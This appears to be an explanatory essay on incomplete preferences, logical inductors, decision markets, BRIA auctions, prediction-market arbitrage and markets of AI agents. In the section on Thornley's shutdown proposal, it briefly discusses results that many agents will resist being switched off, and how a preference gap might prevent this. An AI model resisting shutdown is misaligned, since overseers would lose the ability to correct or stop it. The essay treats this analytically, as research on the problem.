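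Another commenter thought that keeping the mushroom would be a mistake even then, since swapping sometimes leads to a better pizza and otherwise to one that the agent can't rank against mushroom. Thornley showed that this principle leads in a circle. Suppose you can't rank a career in music against one in accountancy, and a dollar more or less in salary doesn't settle it. By the principle:

- Music beats a coin toss between music with a dollar less and accountancy with a dollar more.
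- That coin toss beats accountancy.
- Accountancy beats a coin toss between accountancy with a dollar less and music with a dollar more.
- That coin toss beats music.

Thornley's Caprice Rule is a good answer for one person with unsettled values, but it is less convincing for a group whose members look after their own interests. The rule lets the group stop at anchovy, which John likes less than the mushroom pizza he gave up, and David would rather stop there. John should therefore keep his veto unless David has promised to continue. A group can follow the rule only if its members already trust one another or have signed a contract, so the rule doesn't avoid the need for one.

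### Does a good plan complete the preferences anyway?

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) formalized the reply to Wentworth and Lorell. Under Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, an agent lists the plans it finds acceptable, drops any that were strictly worse than another such plan open to it earlier, and chooses freely among the rest. He proved that an agent following this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. The result covers agents that reconsider their plans at every step, as long as the probability of an event doesn't depend on what they mean to do afterwards. Without that restriction, it holds for agents that use backward induction (working out the last choice first), though backward induction with a simpler rule for incomplete preferences doesn't guarantee it.

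Petersen's rule sometimes requires the agent to remember past options. Suppose an agent trades pepperoni for anchovy and is then offered mushroom. It can't rank mushroom against anchovy, so it might accept and end up with something worse than pepperoni. The rule forbids this because pepperoni was available earlier. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson objects to policies of this kind because, once the pepperoni is gone, nothing still on offer is better than mushroom, so the agent has no reason to rule mushroom out. Thornley replies that the earlier plan only breaks ties, so the agent never acts against a strict preference, whereas an agent with circular preferences would have to do so to escape a money pump. This is a fair reply, but the agent must still care about a past option that no longer affects what it can get.

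*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) agrees with Petersen and concludes that rational agents need not maximise expected utility. It adds a practical reason not to expect complete preferences. Camara (2022) shows that, for a large class of utility functions, an agent can't, in a reasonable time, compute choices that obey the rationality axioms, and has to approximate them.

But there is a worry that an agent that follows a plan may look as if its preferences were complete. Petersen calls this worry trammelling and argues that it confuses what an agent chose with what it was willing to choose. For example, a hungry and thirsty mule stands between hay and water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict that it will end up there, but it could just as well have chosen the water.

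He also considered agents that discover new options along the way. If a longer sequence of choices brings no new outcomes, the agent's freedom to choose doesn't shrink. If new outcomes do appear, it can shrink, but a theorem limits how much. The theorem covers outcomes that fall into classes, where the agent can rank any two outcomes within a class and none across classes. The agent can then always choose freely among at least as many outcomes as there are classes. Mushroom and pepperoni form one class and anchovy another, so the agent can always choose freely between pepperoni and anchovy. The theorem doesn't apply if the menu includes sausage, which David and John both like best, because sausage can be ranked against everything and the classes overlap.

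Wentworth objected in a comment on Petersen's post that this only moves the completion to the start, because the agent picks a plan at time zero and then acts as if it had the complete preferences that fit the plan. David and John's example supports him. If they apply either the Caprice Rule or Petersen's rule before they know their starting pizza, the rule rejects keeping both vetoes, which gives them 2 and 1.5, because dropping both gives them 2.5 and 2. The rule therefore chooses the same policy as the contract.

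Petersen replied that one sequence of choices can't reveal a complete ranking. In a 2024 exchange with another reader, he described a test that uses several menus. An agent offered mushroom, pepperoni or anchovy pizza sometimes picks pepperoni and sometimes anchovy. If it valued those two equally, it would always choose an anchovy pizza with 50 cents attached when one was available. An agent with incomplete preferences might still choose the pepperoni, in which case no complete ranking predicts its behaviour on both menus.

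Petersen and Wentworth are partly answering different questions. Petersen asks what an agent would do if it faced many separate choices, while Wentworth asks how it will behave after it has adopted a plan, and in particular whether it will ever pay to move from one unranked option to another. Wentworth's question matters for Thornley's proposal. *What's Hard About the Shutdown Problem*, a post from October 2023, argues that the behaviour Thornley wants requires a gap in the preferences that an agent's actions reveal, whatever preferences its designers write down. Thornley agreed, and was optimistic about solving the next problem, which is keeping the gap open.

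The disagreement also depends on how an agent should choose over time, which philosophers have not settled. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) lists backward induction among the assumptions behind Thornley's own result that many agents will resist being switched off, and notes that some authors reject backward induction.

Thornley and Petersen have shown that an agent with incomplete preferences need not pass up free gains, which refutes the claim that avoiding such losses implies maximising utility. But their rules are for a single decision-maker, and a market has none. Its traders gain from a shared plan only if they can agree on one and hold each other to it. If they can, Wentworth and Lorell's conclusion is largely right, at least for traders with similar beliefs, and the market acts on one set of preferences for as long as their agreement lasts. Otherwise, the market continues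 to pass up gains, and its choices still depend on which traders have the money.

### Traders that can't sign

The traders in a logical inductor can't make contracts. A trader only places orders for shares, so it has no veto to give up. It also needn't have a utility function, so there may be no sense in which a contract would make it better off.

Two traders can merge in the sense that adding their orders gives another efficiently computable strategy, so the merged trader is already on the algorithm's list with its own budgets. But the original two keep trading alongside it as before, whereas David and John's contract works only because it changes what they do.

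A logical inductor can make its beliefs more coherent without contracts. The double-negation trader profits from a gap between two prices, and its trades help close the gap without any agreement between the traders who opened it. An outsider who notices that David and John are passing up a better pizza can't profit in the same way, because she has to persuade them both to sign a contract.

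## Can a market of traders choose actions as well as form beliefs?

A logical inductor only produces prices, and someone who wants its price for Goldbach's conjecture has no way to direct its computation toward related sentences. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest that another program could use a partly trained logical inductor to estimate which facts are relevant, and sometimes decide to train it further, but they call this speculative.

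To choose actions from market prices, a designer has to add a goal and a rule for acting. If the goal is to succeed at some task, the obvious rule is to take the action with the highest conditional price of success. For an action A, this is the price of "the agent takes A and succeeds" divided by the price of "the agent takes A".

### Why a good action can stay untried

Suppose the conditional price is c. A trader who thinks c is too low can buy one share of "the agent takes A and succeeds" and sell c shares of "the agent takes A". Together, the two trades cost nothing. If the agent takes A, the trader gains 1 − c dollars on a success and loses c on a failure. If the agent does something else, the shares are worthless and the trader breaks even.

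Suppose an agent chooses every day between A and B. Everyone knows that A succeeds half the time. B succeeds 90% of the time, but a Kelly bettor with $90 puts its chance at 10%, and only a second bettor, with $10, correctly puts it at 90%. The conditional price of success given B is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 18 cents, so the agent chooses A. The bets on B are then called off, the traders still have $90 and $10, and the price stays at 18 cents every day. If the agent tried B, the price would quickly become more accurate. One success would multiply the second bettor's money by 0.9/0.18, to $50, and raise the price to 50 cents. A second success would raise it to 82 cents.

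*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) notes that logical inductors have the same problem, and credits the point to Scott Garrabrant. The standard example is an agent that can take either $5 or $10. There is a logical inductor in which one trader starts with most of the money and bets as if taking the $10 would yield nothing, so the agent takes the $5. The trader's bets about the $5 are accurate and its bets about the $10 never settle, so it loses nothing and can do the same the next day. No other trader can profit from the mistake, so the logical induction criterion permits it.

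This is a case of a general difficulty with reasoning from false assumptions. Before Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's last theorem, a mathematician could sensibly say that if it were false, certain strange elliptic curves would exist. Now that we have a proof, we can derive anything from the theorem's negation, including 1 = 2. An agent's program is also a mathematical object. If the program takes the $5, the price of the false sentence "this program takes the $10" tends to zero, and calculating the conditional price requires dividing by that price. Garrabrant and colleagues think a logical inductor's beliefs about such cases may often be reasonable, but they have not proved this.

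### Acting at random

One remedy is for the agent to take every action occasionally at random. If the agent in the example tries B on 1% of days, the first trial comes after about 100 days on average, and the price of B will probably overtake that of A after a few trials. From then on, the agent has to keep taking A on 1% of days, which loses it 0.4 successes per hundred days. The loss is this small only because neither action can do serious harm. If one of them were fatal, the agent would survive for about 100 days on average.

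Random action also helps with a different problem, which appears even when every bet settles. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, a blog post by Dynomight, criticises futarchy, a proposal to make policy by following conditional prices. People with high vitamin D levels are less likely to die, mostly because they are also richer, thinner and healthier. A market on someone's death should therefore show a lower price conditional on high vitamin D, even if every trader thinks the vitamin does nothing. The price is correct, but it doesn't measure the effect of taking a supplement. An agent that acts on such prices can likewise mistake a correlation for an effect of its own action if it tends to take that action only in favourable circumstances. Choosing the action at random removes the correlation, as in randomised medical trials.

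However, random trials can mislead an agent whose environment predicts its behaviour. Oesterheld and colleagues give an example with two options. Let p be the probability that the agent picks option 1. Option 1 pays 0.25 + 0.5p dollars, and option 2 pays 0.25p dollars more. If the agent nearly always picks option 1, with p at 0.99, the options pay 74.5 cents and 99.25 cents. Its rare trials of option 2 pay much more, so it switches. Once p has fallen to 0.01, the options pay only 25.5 and 25.75 cents, so following the evidence has cost the agent about two thirds of its income.

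Many learning algorithms aim to minimise regret. Here, regret is the difference between what the agent earned and what the best option would have paid. In this example it is p²/4, which is smallest when the agent always picks option 2, even though the agent then earns the least. Oesterheld and colleagues conclude that a theory of rational choice shouldn't require agents to randomise or to minimise regret. They accept that a computer can almost always randomise in practice, but find it odd for a theory to depend on that.

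### Traders who profit from a bad decision

The examples so far assume that traders bet on what they believe, but traders may have reason not to when the market's prices determine what happens. Robin Hanson proposed markets of this kind, called decision markets, in 1999. Each possible action has its own market, the decision maker takes the action with the best price, and bets in the other markets are void.

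*Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, describes a manager who wants to hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish a project on time. The prices are 60% for developer A and 80% for developer B. A trader knows that A's real chance is 70% and agrees with the price for B. If she corrects only A's price, the manager hires B, her bet on A is void and she earns nothing. If she also pushes B's price below 70%, the manager hires A and her misleading trades on B are void. With Hanson's logarithmic market maker and b at $100, she expects to make 100 × (0.7 ln(0.7/0.6) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.4)), or $2.16, by getting the manager to hire the worse developer.

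Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2010 that if the decision maker always takes the action that looks best, no scoring rule can make honest reporting the best choice for every trader. Chen and colleagues extended the result to any decision rule that ever gives some action zero probability. If two traders disagree only about an action that the decision maker is certain not to take, their disagreement never affects a payment, so any given report earns both of them the same on average. No payment rule can therefore make each of them strictly prefer to report her own belief.

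If every action has some chance of being taken, the market maker can give traders an incentive to be honest by dividing each payment by the probability of the action taken. Suppose the manager hires the favourite with probability 95% and the other developer with probability 5%. If the trader is honest, the manager hires A one time in 20, and the trader then receives 20 times the usual payment, which is still $2.16 on average. Lying about B no longer raises this average, and it costs her money whenever the manager hires B. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) compares the manager to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. Students will prepare equally for every question if each might be marked and the less likely ones count for proportionately more.

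The guarantee covers traders who consider only the payment for their current forecast, so bluffing remains possible. Providing it is also expensive. With b at $100 and two outcomes, an ordinary market maker can lose at most $69.31. That limit rises to $1,386 if the action taken had a 5% chance of being chosen, and to $69,315 if it had a 0.1% chance. The decision maker therefore cannot make a bad action very unlikely without accepting a large maximum loss.

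That is tolerable when little is lost by testing an action. *Replication Markets* (2020) describes a scheme for forecasting whether scientific studies would replicate, in which each study might have a flat 5% chance of a replication attempt, with payments in its market multiplied by 20. For choices that matter more, *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) suggests paying experts for forecasts of an observable proxy, so that their scores don't depend on the decision and the decision maker can simply take the best action. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) still describes decision-making by such markets as a hard problem in general.

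Chen and colleagues also found that a decision maker with only one expert can avoid randomness by asking her what to do instead of what would happen. For example, a company that wants the highest expected profit can pay her a fixed fraction of the profit, and she will recommend the action she expects to be most profitable. Nobody has to evaluate the actions the company didn't take.

### Hypotheses that make promises

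Oesterheld and colleagues build a theory of choice on a similar idea, with a population of advisers. Each day, their agent faces a new set of options, picks one, and announces an estimate of the reward it will receive. It then receives a reward between 0 and 1, which can be thought of as dollars. The theory assigns no reward to options the agent doesn't take.

The theory has hypotheses in place of traders. A hypothesis is a rule that maps each day's options to a recommended option and a promised reward. The set of hypotheses might contain every rule computable within some time limit. An agent is a boundedly rational inductive agent, or BRIA, for that set if it meets two requirements.

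**No overestimation.** The agent's estimates must not exceed its rewards on average in the long run. If e_t is the estimate on day t and r_t is the reward, then for any positive number, however small,

(1/T) Σ (e_t − r_t)

must eventually stay below it as the number of days T grows.

**Coverage.** A hypothesis outpromises the agent on any day when its promise is higher than the agent's estimate. If this happens on only finitely many days, the agent needs no excuse. Otherwise it must have tested the hypothesis and found it wanting. A test is a day on which the agent does what the hypothesis recommends, and the record of a hypothesis with promises h_t is

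Σ (r_t − h_t), summed over the tests so far.

On the days when the hypothesis outpromises the agent, this record must tend to minus infinity.

Each requirement is easy to meet alone. An agent that always estimates 0 never overestimates, and one that always estimates 1 can't be outpromised. Together, the requirements force the agent to earn what the reliable hypotheses promise. Suppose the $5 and the $10 give rewards of 0.5 and 1. The promise of the hypothesis "take the $10 and expect 1" holds in every test, so the hypothesis's record never falls below zero. The agent can therefore estimate less than 1 on only finitely many days. Since it can't overestimate in the long run, it must earn 1 on average, which means taking the $10 on all but a vanishing fraction of days.

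The same reasoning works for bets on logic. Suppose the agent can choose between a sure payment of x_t dollars and a bet that pays a dollar if a remote binary digit of π is 1. A hypothesis that recommends the sure payment and promises x_t is always right. If nobody can predict such digits with the computing power available, a hypothesis that recommends the bet and promises 0.49 will gain about a cent per test on average. Similar hypotheses promise 0.499, 0.4999 and so on. In the limit, the agent's estimates must therefore be at least the larger of x_t and 0.5, and the agent can earn that much only by betting on the digit when x_t is below 0.5 and taking the payment when it is above.

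Promises are necessary because average rewards can rank a worse rule above a better one. Suppose the options are worth 60 and 90 cents on good days and 10 and 40 cents on bad days. One rule always takes the best option. A second takes the worst option above 50 cents if there is one, and otherwise the best. If the agent tests the better rule only on bad days and the worse rule only on good days, the better rule averages 40 cents and the worse one 60. A hypothesis that uses the better rule can promise 90 cents on good days and 40 on bad ones, and it earns what it promised whichever days the agent tests it.

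The theory also handles an option designed to defeat the agent. In the Simplified Adversarial Offer, one option pays 50 cents, and the other pays a dollar if the agent's program takes the 50 cents and nothing if it doesn't. A logically omniscient agent would know which option it was going to take, and therefore that the other was better. Low regret is also impossible, because whichever option the agent takes, the other would have paid 50 cents more. A BRIA learns to take the 50 cents, because the hypothesis that recommends it predicts the reward correctly, while any hypothesis that predicts more for the other option fails every test, since that option pays nothing when the agent takes it.

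### The auction

An auction among the hypotheses produces an agent that meets both requirements. Each hypothesis has an account, which starts empty and receives a small allowance every day. A hypothesis bids its promise, or everything in its account if it has less than it promised. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and announces the winning bid as its estimate. The winner pays its bid and receives the day's reward:

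new wealth = old wealth + allowance + reward − bid.

The other hypotheses only receive their allowances.

Suppose option A always pays 50 cents and option B always pays 90. A cautious hypothesis recommends A and promises 50 cents, a boastful one recommends A and promises a dollar, and an informed one recommends B and promises 90 cents. At this point in the auction they have 60, 80 and 42 cents respectively, and each receives an allowance of 5 cents a round.

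| Round | Cautious bid | Boastful bid | Informed bid | Agent takes | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 80 | 42 | A | 50 |
| 2 | 50 | 55 | 47 | A | 50 |
| 3 | 50 | 55 | 52 | A | 50 |
| 4 | 50 | 55 | 57 | B | 90 |
| 5 | 50 | 60 | 90 | B | 90 |

The boastful hypothesis pays 80 cents for a reward of 50 and can never again afford such a large bid so soon. The informed hypothesis has too little money at first to back its promise in full, but its allowance eventually lets it win once. It pays 57 cents, receives 90, and can bid the full amount it promises from then on. The boastful hypothesis saves its allowance until round 12, when it bids 95 cents, wins, and loses 45 cents. In the full algorithm, the allowances shrink, so such tests become rarer but never stop.

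The agent can't overestimate for long, because the winners have paid the sum of the estimates and received the sum of the rewards, so their combined loss equals the total overestimation. No account ever goes below zero, so this loss can't exceed the total allowance. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest giving hypothesis i an allowance of 1/(t × i²) dollars on day t. Over 1,000 days, these allowances total at most $12.31, or about 1.2 cents a day, and the daily average tends to zero.

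Coverage also follows from the allowance. A hypothesis with at least a dollar can bid its full promise, so it can't outpromise the agent. A hypothesis that outpromises the agent infinitely often must therefore have less than a dollar each time it does so. Because its total allowance grows without limit, it must keep winning auctions and losing nearly all of that allowance in them.

The agent needs only slightly more computing time than its hypotheses, by a factor that can grow as slowly as the designer likes. If it had no extra time, a hypothesis could compute the agent's choice, recommend a different action and promise a dollar for it. The agent would never take the recommended action, so it would never test the hypothesis.

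### What a BRIA is guaranteed

Oesterheld and colleagues prove several theorems about every BRIA that covers all efficiently computable hypotheses, whether or not it runs an auction.

If an efficient program can find an option each day t with a guaranteed reward of at least L_t, and can compute L_t, then the agent's long-run average reward is at least the average of L_t. In particular, nobody can keep extracting money from an agent that could have taken a fixed sum instead.

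A similar theorem covers lotteries. If each day's options include a lottery with an efficiently computable mean, and the draws are independent, then with probability 1 the agent earns at least the average of those means in the long run. When nothing more can be known about the lotteries than their means, the agent comes to choose like someone who maximises expected reward, although its definition doesn't involve expected values. The theorem also holds for payoffs that are fixed but unpredictable, such as remote digits of π, provided no rule within the agent's computing power can select days on which the payoffs average more or less than their supposed means. This condition must also hold for the days the agent itself chooses for tests, since otherwise the tests could be biased.

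The last main result concerns two BRIAs playing a game against each other. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose both players get 75 cents if they cooperate and 25 cents if they defect, while a lone defector gets a dollar and the other player gets nothing. Defecting guarantees a player at least 25 cents, so each BRIA will average at least that in the long run. But for any pattern of joint play that gives both players more than 25 cents on average, some pair of BRIAs converges to a pattern arbitrarily close to it. Two BRIAs can therefore cooperate on nearly every day, whereas agents that minimise regret always end up defecting.

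Suppose both agents estimate 70 cents and cooperate with each other on 96% of days, which earns them at least 72 cents on average. On the other days, one agent tests an action while the other gives the reply that hurts it most. An agent that tests "defect and expect a dollar" therefore always faces a defector and earns 25 cents, so the strategy gets a very poor record. The agent never learns that defecting on an ordinary day would have earned the dollar.

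This shows that cooperation is compatible with the criterion, even though each agent cares only about the current day's reward and makes no threats about the future. It is weaker evidence that BRIAs would cooperate in practice, because the proof uses two agents designed together so that each one's tests coincide with the other's punishments. A different pair could settle into almost constant defection.

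All these guarantees are asymptotic, like most of those for logical inductors. An agent may choose terribly for its first million days and still be a BRIA. The auction's limit on overestimation holds every day, but it doesn't ensure good choices. Suppose the informed hypothesis were tenth on the list and a cautious one kept bidding 50 cents. With the suggested allowances, the informed hypothesis would need about 3 × 10^21 days to save enough to outbid the cautious one. If the allowances shrank as 1/√t instead of 1/t, the wait would be about 660 days, but the permitted overestimation after 1,000 days would rise from 1.2 cents a day to about 10.

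The auction also doesn't remove the danger of exploration. It improves on random trials, because the agent tries an action only if some hypothesis has recommended it and paid for the trial. But a hypothesis that keeps promising very high rewards from a disastrous action will still win occasionally. This is acceptable in the theory because rewards are never negative and the agent counts each day's reward separately.

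### Where the goal comes from

The hypotheses in the auction need not have preferences, unlike Alice and Bob, who wanted different goods. They gain money only if the agent receives rewards, so as money moves from one hypothesis to another, the agent learns which advice leads to rewards. The market's goal, if it has one, is the reward, which is set by the designer or the environment.

The auction starts from a single number that already ranks every result, which the committee of David and John lacked. It therefore doesn't show how a group with conflicting preferences could come to act as one agent. A designer who wanted the auction to serve both of them would first have to decide how to weigh pepperoni for one against anchovy for the other.

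The goal is also short-sighted, because a BRIA learns to choose whichever option gives the highest reward today, even if that leaves it with worse options tomorrow. Spending a day thinking about Goldbach's conjecture brings no reward until later, so the agent has no reason to do it unless someone rewards the thinking itself. Oesterheld and colleagues mention that auctions for combinations of decisions could let hypotheses plan across several days, but they don't develop the idea.

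The estimates also can't replace a logical inductor's prices, because they concern only the reward from the option the agent takes. They don't form a set of probabilities, and they need not be consistent with logical relations between sentences. Oesterheld and colleagues ask whether a stronger criterion could provide both kinds of guarantee. They conjecture that a logical inductor whose choices include some randomness could be used to build a BRIA, which would give one agent both coherent beliefs in the limit and a way to act on them.

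## What happens when such markets are run?

Most theorems about logical inductors and BRIAs concern the long run, so no finite record can refute them. Records of real markets can still show how quickly traders close gaps between related prices, and what stops them. Polymarket, a large blockchain-based prediction market, is useful for this because anyone can read its trades.

### Gaps between related contracts

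Many questions on Polymarket have several possible answers, with a "yes" share and a "no" share for each. Exactly one "yes" share will pay $1, so the "yes" prices should sum to $1. Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues (2025), in *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, examined 1,578 such questions that closed between April 2024 and April 2025, and found that 662 had allowed a guaranteed profit at some point. They estimate that traders made $29.0 million this way, and another $10.6 million when the "yes" and "no" prices for a single answer didn't sum to $1. Ten accounts took about a fifth of the total, and the most successful made $2.0 million in 4,049 transactions.

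Logical relations between separate questions were much harder to find. Saguillo and colleagues had a language model compare 46,360 pairs of markets on the 2024 US election. Of the 374 candidates that passed an automatic check, only 13 passed a check by hand. Traders had made about $95,000 from those 13.

The larger profit estimates are probably far too high, because Saguillo and colleagues treated an account's purchases as a single deliberate trade even if they were many minutes apart. Suppose someone buys "yes" at 40 cents, hears some news, and buys "no" at 50 cents half an hour later. She has paid 90 cents for a guaranteed dollar, but she risked a loss until she made the second purchase.

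Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026), in *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, used stricter criteria. They counted a profit only if the trader either bought a complete set of shares within ten minutes or converted shares bought within about the previous ten seconds. They found $291,424 in such profits for the same year, about 1% of the $29.0 million.

They left out gaps between "yes" and "no" on a single answer because Polymarket's software prevents them. An offer to buy "yes" at 40 cents automatically becomes an offer to sell "no" at 60. In a week of data containing 308 million messages, Gebele and colleagues found only 20 mismatches, which they attribute to faults in the data feed. The exchange therefore enforces this part of the market's coherence without needing traders.

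Basketball markets are a better test of what traders can do. A team that wins by at least two points also wins the game, so a share that pays if the team wins by at least two shouldn't cost more than a share that pays if it wins at all. Polymarket trades the two shares separately, and its software doesn't connect their prices. In *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets*, Cheng, Yang and Zou (2026) followed 173 games and found 290 periods in which a trader could have profited from a violation of this rule. During play, the violations lasted a median of 16 seconds and took up 0.18% of the time. The median profit was about 1%, and in three quarters of cases a trader could have bought only about 15 shares on average. Cheng and colleagues checked prices every four or five seconds, so they will have missed the shortest violations.

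This supports the idea that traders enforce the logical relations they can detect. It also suggests how much incoherence they leave, since a 1% profit on 15 shares is at most 15 cents.

### Why some gaps stay open

Other gaps last much longer. Gebele and colleagues timed 624 gaps among the answers to the same question in April and May 2026, and 366 lasted at least 50 minutes.

One reason is that closing a gap ties up money. A trader who buys one "yes" share in each outcome for a total of 97 cents is sure to gain 3 cents, but she may have to wait months for the dollar. In the logical induction algorithm, Budgeter would credit her with the 3 cents immediately and she could keep trading, because the set is worth $1 in every plausible world. On Polymarket she can't use the 97 cents until the question closes.

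Polymarket has a tool that releases the money early. Suppose a question has three answers, A, B and C. A "no" share on A and a "no" share on B together pay $1 if A or B is right and $2 if C is right. A dollar in cash and a "yes" share on C pay the same. The tool lets traders convert the two "no" shares into the cash and the "yes" share at any time, but they can't do the reverse.

Gebele and colleagues found 2,098 gaps in the direction the tool doesn't support and 36 in the direction it does. A sample from before the tool existed shows no imbalance, although the exchange also set prices differently then. Across all their data, traders made $1.09 million with the tool and $32,000 by completing sets and holding them until the question closed. Ten addresses made about 75% of the profit from the tool. The median profit per conversion fell from about $1 in mid-2024 to 8 cents in early 2026, as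 one would expect if more traders were competing for the same gaps.

Price gaps between exchanges are even more persistent. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price*, matched equivalent contracts on ten platforms and found that prices typically stayed 2–4% apart after trading costs, even for the most heavily traded contracts. Before the 2024 US presidential election, the price of a contract on a Trump victory differed between Polymarket and Kalshi by about 3 cents on average and at times by 7. A trader can't cancel a share on one exchange against a share on the other, so she has to pay for both and wait for the contracts to settle.

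A trader also has to read the rules carefully. Polymarket's contract depended on news organisations calling the election for Trump, while Kalshi's depended on his inauguration. Two apparently identical contracts on New York's highest temperature used weather stations in different parts of the city.

In the market model, two exchanges with separate money are more like two reasoners than one. Traders who use both can bring the two sets of beliefs closer, but only as far as their money allows.

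### Are the prices right?

Prices can be coherent and still be poor forecasts. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (Moshrefi, 2026) studied 23 million Kalshi trades on American basketball, baseball and ice hockey games. Prices were almost perfectly calibrated between four hours and 30 minutes before the end of a game, but not in the last ten minutes. In those last minutes of ice hockey games, for instance, teams priced between 10 and 40 cents almost never won, and teams priced well over 50 cents nearly always did.

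Moshrefi suggests that people who had bet on the losing team were overpaying for shares in the leading team as insurance. This seems backwards, because overpaying would have made the leading team's shares too expensive, and they were too cheap. Moshrefi also mentions late, uninformed traders, who would fit the data better if they were buying shares in teams about to lose.

Kalshi also sells parlays, which pay only if every one of several bets wins. If the bets are on different games, the results should be nearly independent, so a parlay should cost about the product of the separate prices. Moshrefi compared 12,639 parlays with this product, using only prices from the well-calibrated period. The median parlay on two to four games cost within 1% of the product, but the median cost 7% more than the product with eight games and 22% more with ten. Parlays that cost 30 cents paid out only about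 24% of the time. This shows that a market can price individual games well and still price their combinations badly. The mispricing isn't a Dutch book, because independence is a fact about the games, not a law of logic.

The direction of the bias also varies by subject. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026), which covers 353 million trades on 429,000 contracts, reports that political prices are too close to 50 cents, while prices for short-term weather forecasts are too far from it.

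If a logical inductor gets feedback in time, eventually no efficient rule can pick out prices that are biased on average. In real markets, rules as simple as "parlays on ten games" and "hockey trades in the last ten minutes" pick out biased prices. These bets settle within hours, so slow feedback can't explain the biases. Exploiting them may cost too much, or traders may not have noticed them yet.

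### Buying the right to act

Prediction markets only forecast, but computer scientists have also built markets whose traders choose actions. The BRIA auction from the previous section pays each winner only that day's reward, so it gives no credit for an action whose reward comes later. John Holland's bucket brigade was an early attempt to solve this problem, in the 1980s. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2025) traces its history. Holland's traders were rules of the form "if this condition holds, do that", and they bid for the right to post messages on a shared board. A rule that won paid its bid to the rules that had acted before it.

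Eric Baum's Hayek machine, named after the economist Friedrich Hayek, made ownership stricter. One rule at a time owns the right to act and to collect any reward. After acting, it sells this right to the highest bidder, so it can profit by leaving the environment in a state that another rule will pay for.

Suppose a robot has to clear a block, pick up the block underneath and put it on a stack, and receives a reward of 100 cents only when the stack is complete. Rule A can do the first step, B the second and C the third. A pays its bid to the house, B pays A, and C pays B and collects the reward.

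| Winning bids for steps 1, 2 and 3 | A's profit | B's profit | C's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5 | 0 | 0 | 95 |
| 5, 5, 90 | 0 | 85 | 10 |
| 5, 80, 90 | 75 | 10 | 10 |
| 70, 80, 90 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

At first only C profits. Any other rule that can do C's job can bid more than 5 cents and still profit, so competition raises the price of the third step to 90 cents. B receives that money, so other rules begin to compete for the second step, and then for the first in the same way. Each bid ends up close to the reward the robot can expect from that point on.

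Rules lose money on mistakes in the same way. If a rule pays 80 cents for the second step and then knocks over the stack, the third step will sell for little, and the rule will lose most of its 80 cents. This penalizes the faulty rule without a central program having to work out which step caused the failure.

Baum and Igor Durdanovic reported an early test in 2000, in which an economy of this kind started from random programs and learned to solve large block-stacking puzzles. The result was evidence that payments between rules could assign credit over long chains of actions. In 2020, Michael Chang and colleagues studied markets that use Vickrey auctions, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. They proved that when no agent can gain by changing its bid, the market as a whole follows the best possible policy.

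### Classifiers that bet

A simulated market can also learn to classify. Suppose each trader is a program that estimates the probability that a photograph shows a cat. The market price combines these estimates, and the bets settle when the trainer reveals what the photograph shows. If the programs are Kelly bettors, the regret bound from the rain market applies to any sequence of photographs.

*Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) mentions several designs, including a market by Amos Storkey and colleagues in which traders have isoelastic utilities. This family includes the Kelly bettor's logarithmic utility, as well as utilities for bolder and more cautious traders. Changing the traders' attitude to risk therefore changes how the market combines the same classifiers. For example, He and Treich's result implies that bolder traders will tend to produce less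 confident answers.

Adrian Barbu and Nathan Lay's market lets specialised classifiers bet on only some examples. A classifier that is good only at photographs taken at night can decline to bet on the rest and keep its money. An ordinary weighted average, by contrast, needs an answer from every classifier about every photograph.

### Neural networks as markets

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh argue that markets like these include neural networks as a special case. They call the Hayek machine's design a deep market because the whole state of the world passes from one owner to the next. They prove that every standard network of fully connected layers has a deep market that produces the same output. Each layer becomes an agent that buys a list of numbers, transforms it and sells the result to the next layer.

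The proof is less impressive than the claim because it requires a network that has already been trained. It starts with agents for every possible setting of a layer's weights, then gives money only to the agents whose settings match the network. Like Wentworth's balancing trader, these agents show what a market can represent, but the proof doesn't show that bidding would find the right weights.

Their second result concerns backpropagation, the usual method for training neural networks. Backpropagation works backwards from the output to calculate how a small change in each number inside the network would affect the final score. Wentworth pointed out in 2018 that prices in a competitive market carry similar information.

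Suppose bread sells for $3 a kilo, and an extra kilo of flour makes 1.4 kilos of bread. A baker can pay up to 1.4 × $3, or $4.20, for the flour. If an extra kilo of wheat makes 0.75 kilos of flour and 0.25 kilos of bran, and bran sells for 40 cents a kilo, a miller can pay up to 0.75 × $4.20 + 0.25 × $0.40, or $3.25, for the wheat. In general,

price of an input = Σ (extra output per unit of input × price of that output).

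Backpropagation uses the same formula but replaces the price with the effect on the final score. Wentworth's argument covered a single chain of producers. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh extend it to "wide markets", in which many agents own and transform different goods at the same time.

They report no experiments and acknowledge two obstacles. Finding equilibrium prices for many goods is often computationally intractable, and trying out agents blindly is less efficient than backpropagation, which shows how to improve each weight. They suggest markets of language models would be more practical.

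### Traders that are language models

*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes such a market, modelled on the Hayek machine. The agents all run on the same language model, but each has its own instructions for when to bid and what to do. The highest bidder acts, pays its bid to the previous winner and collects any reward. Every agent also pays rent. Revised versions replace agents that go bankrupt, and the richest agents produce slightly altered copies of themselves. A new agent's bid is set just above its rivals' bids, so it wins at least one chance to act. This is a much cruder safeguard than the BRIA's repeated tests.

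In its best run, a population of small Llama agents, each limited to one role and short answers, raised its score on a set of competition mathematics problems from 15.9% to 57.0%. The average over runs was 43.9%, lower than the 51.9% scored by a single agent without these limits.

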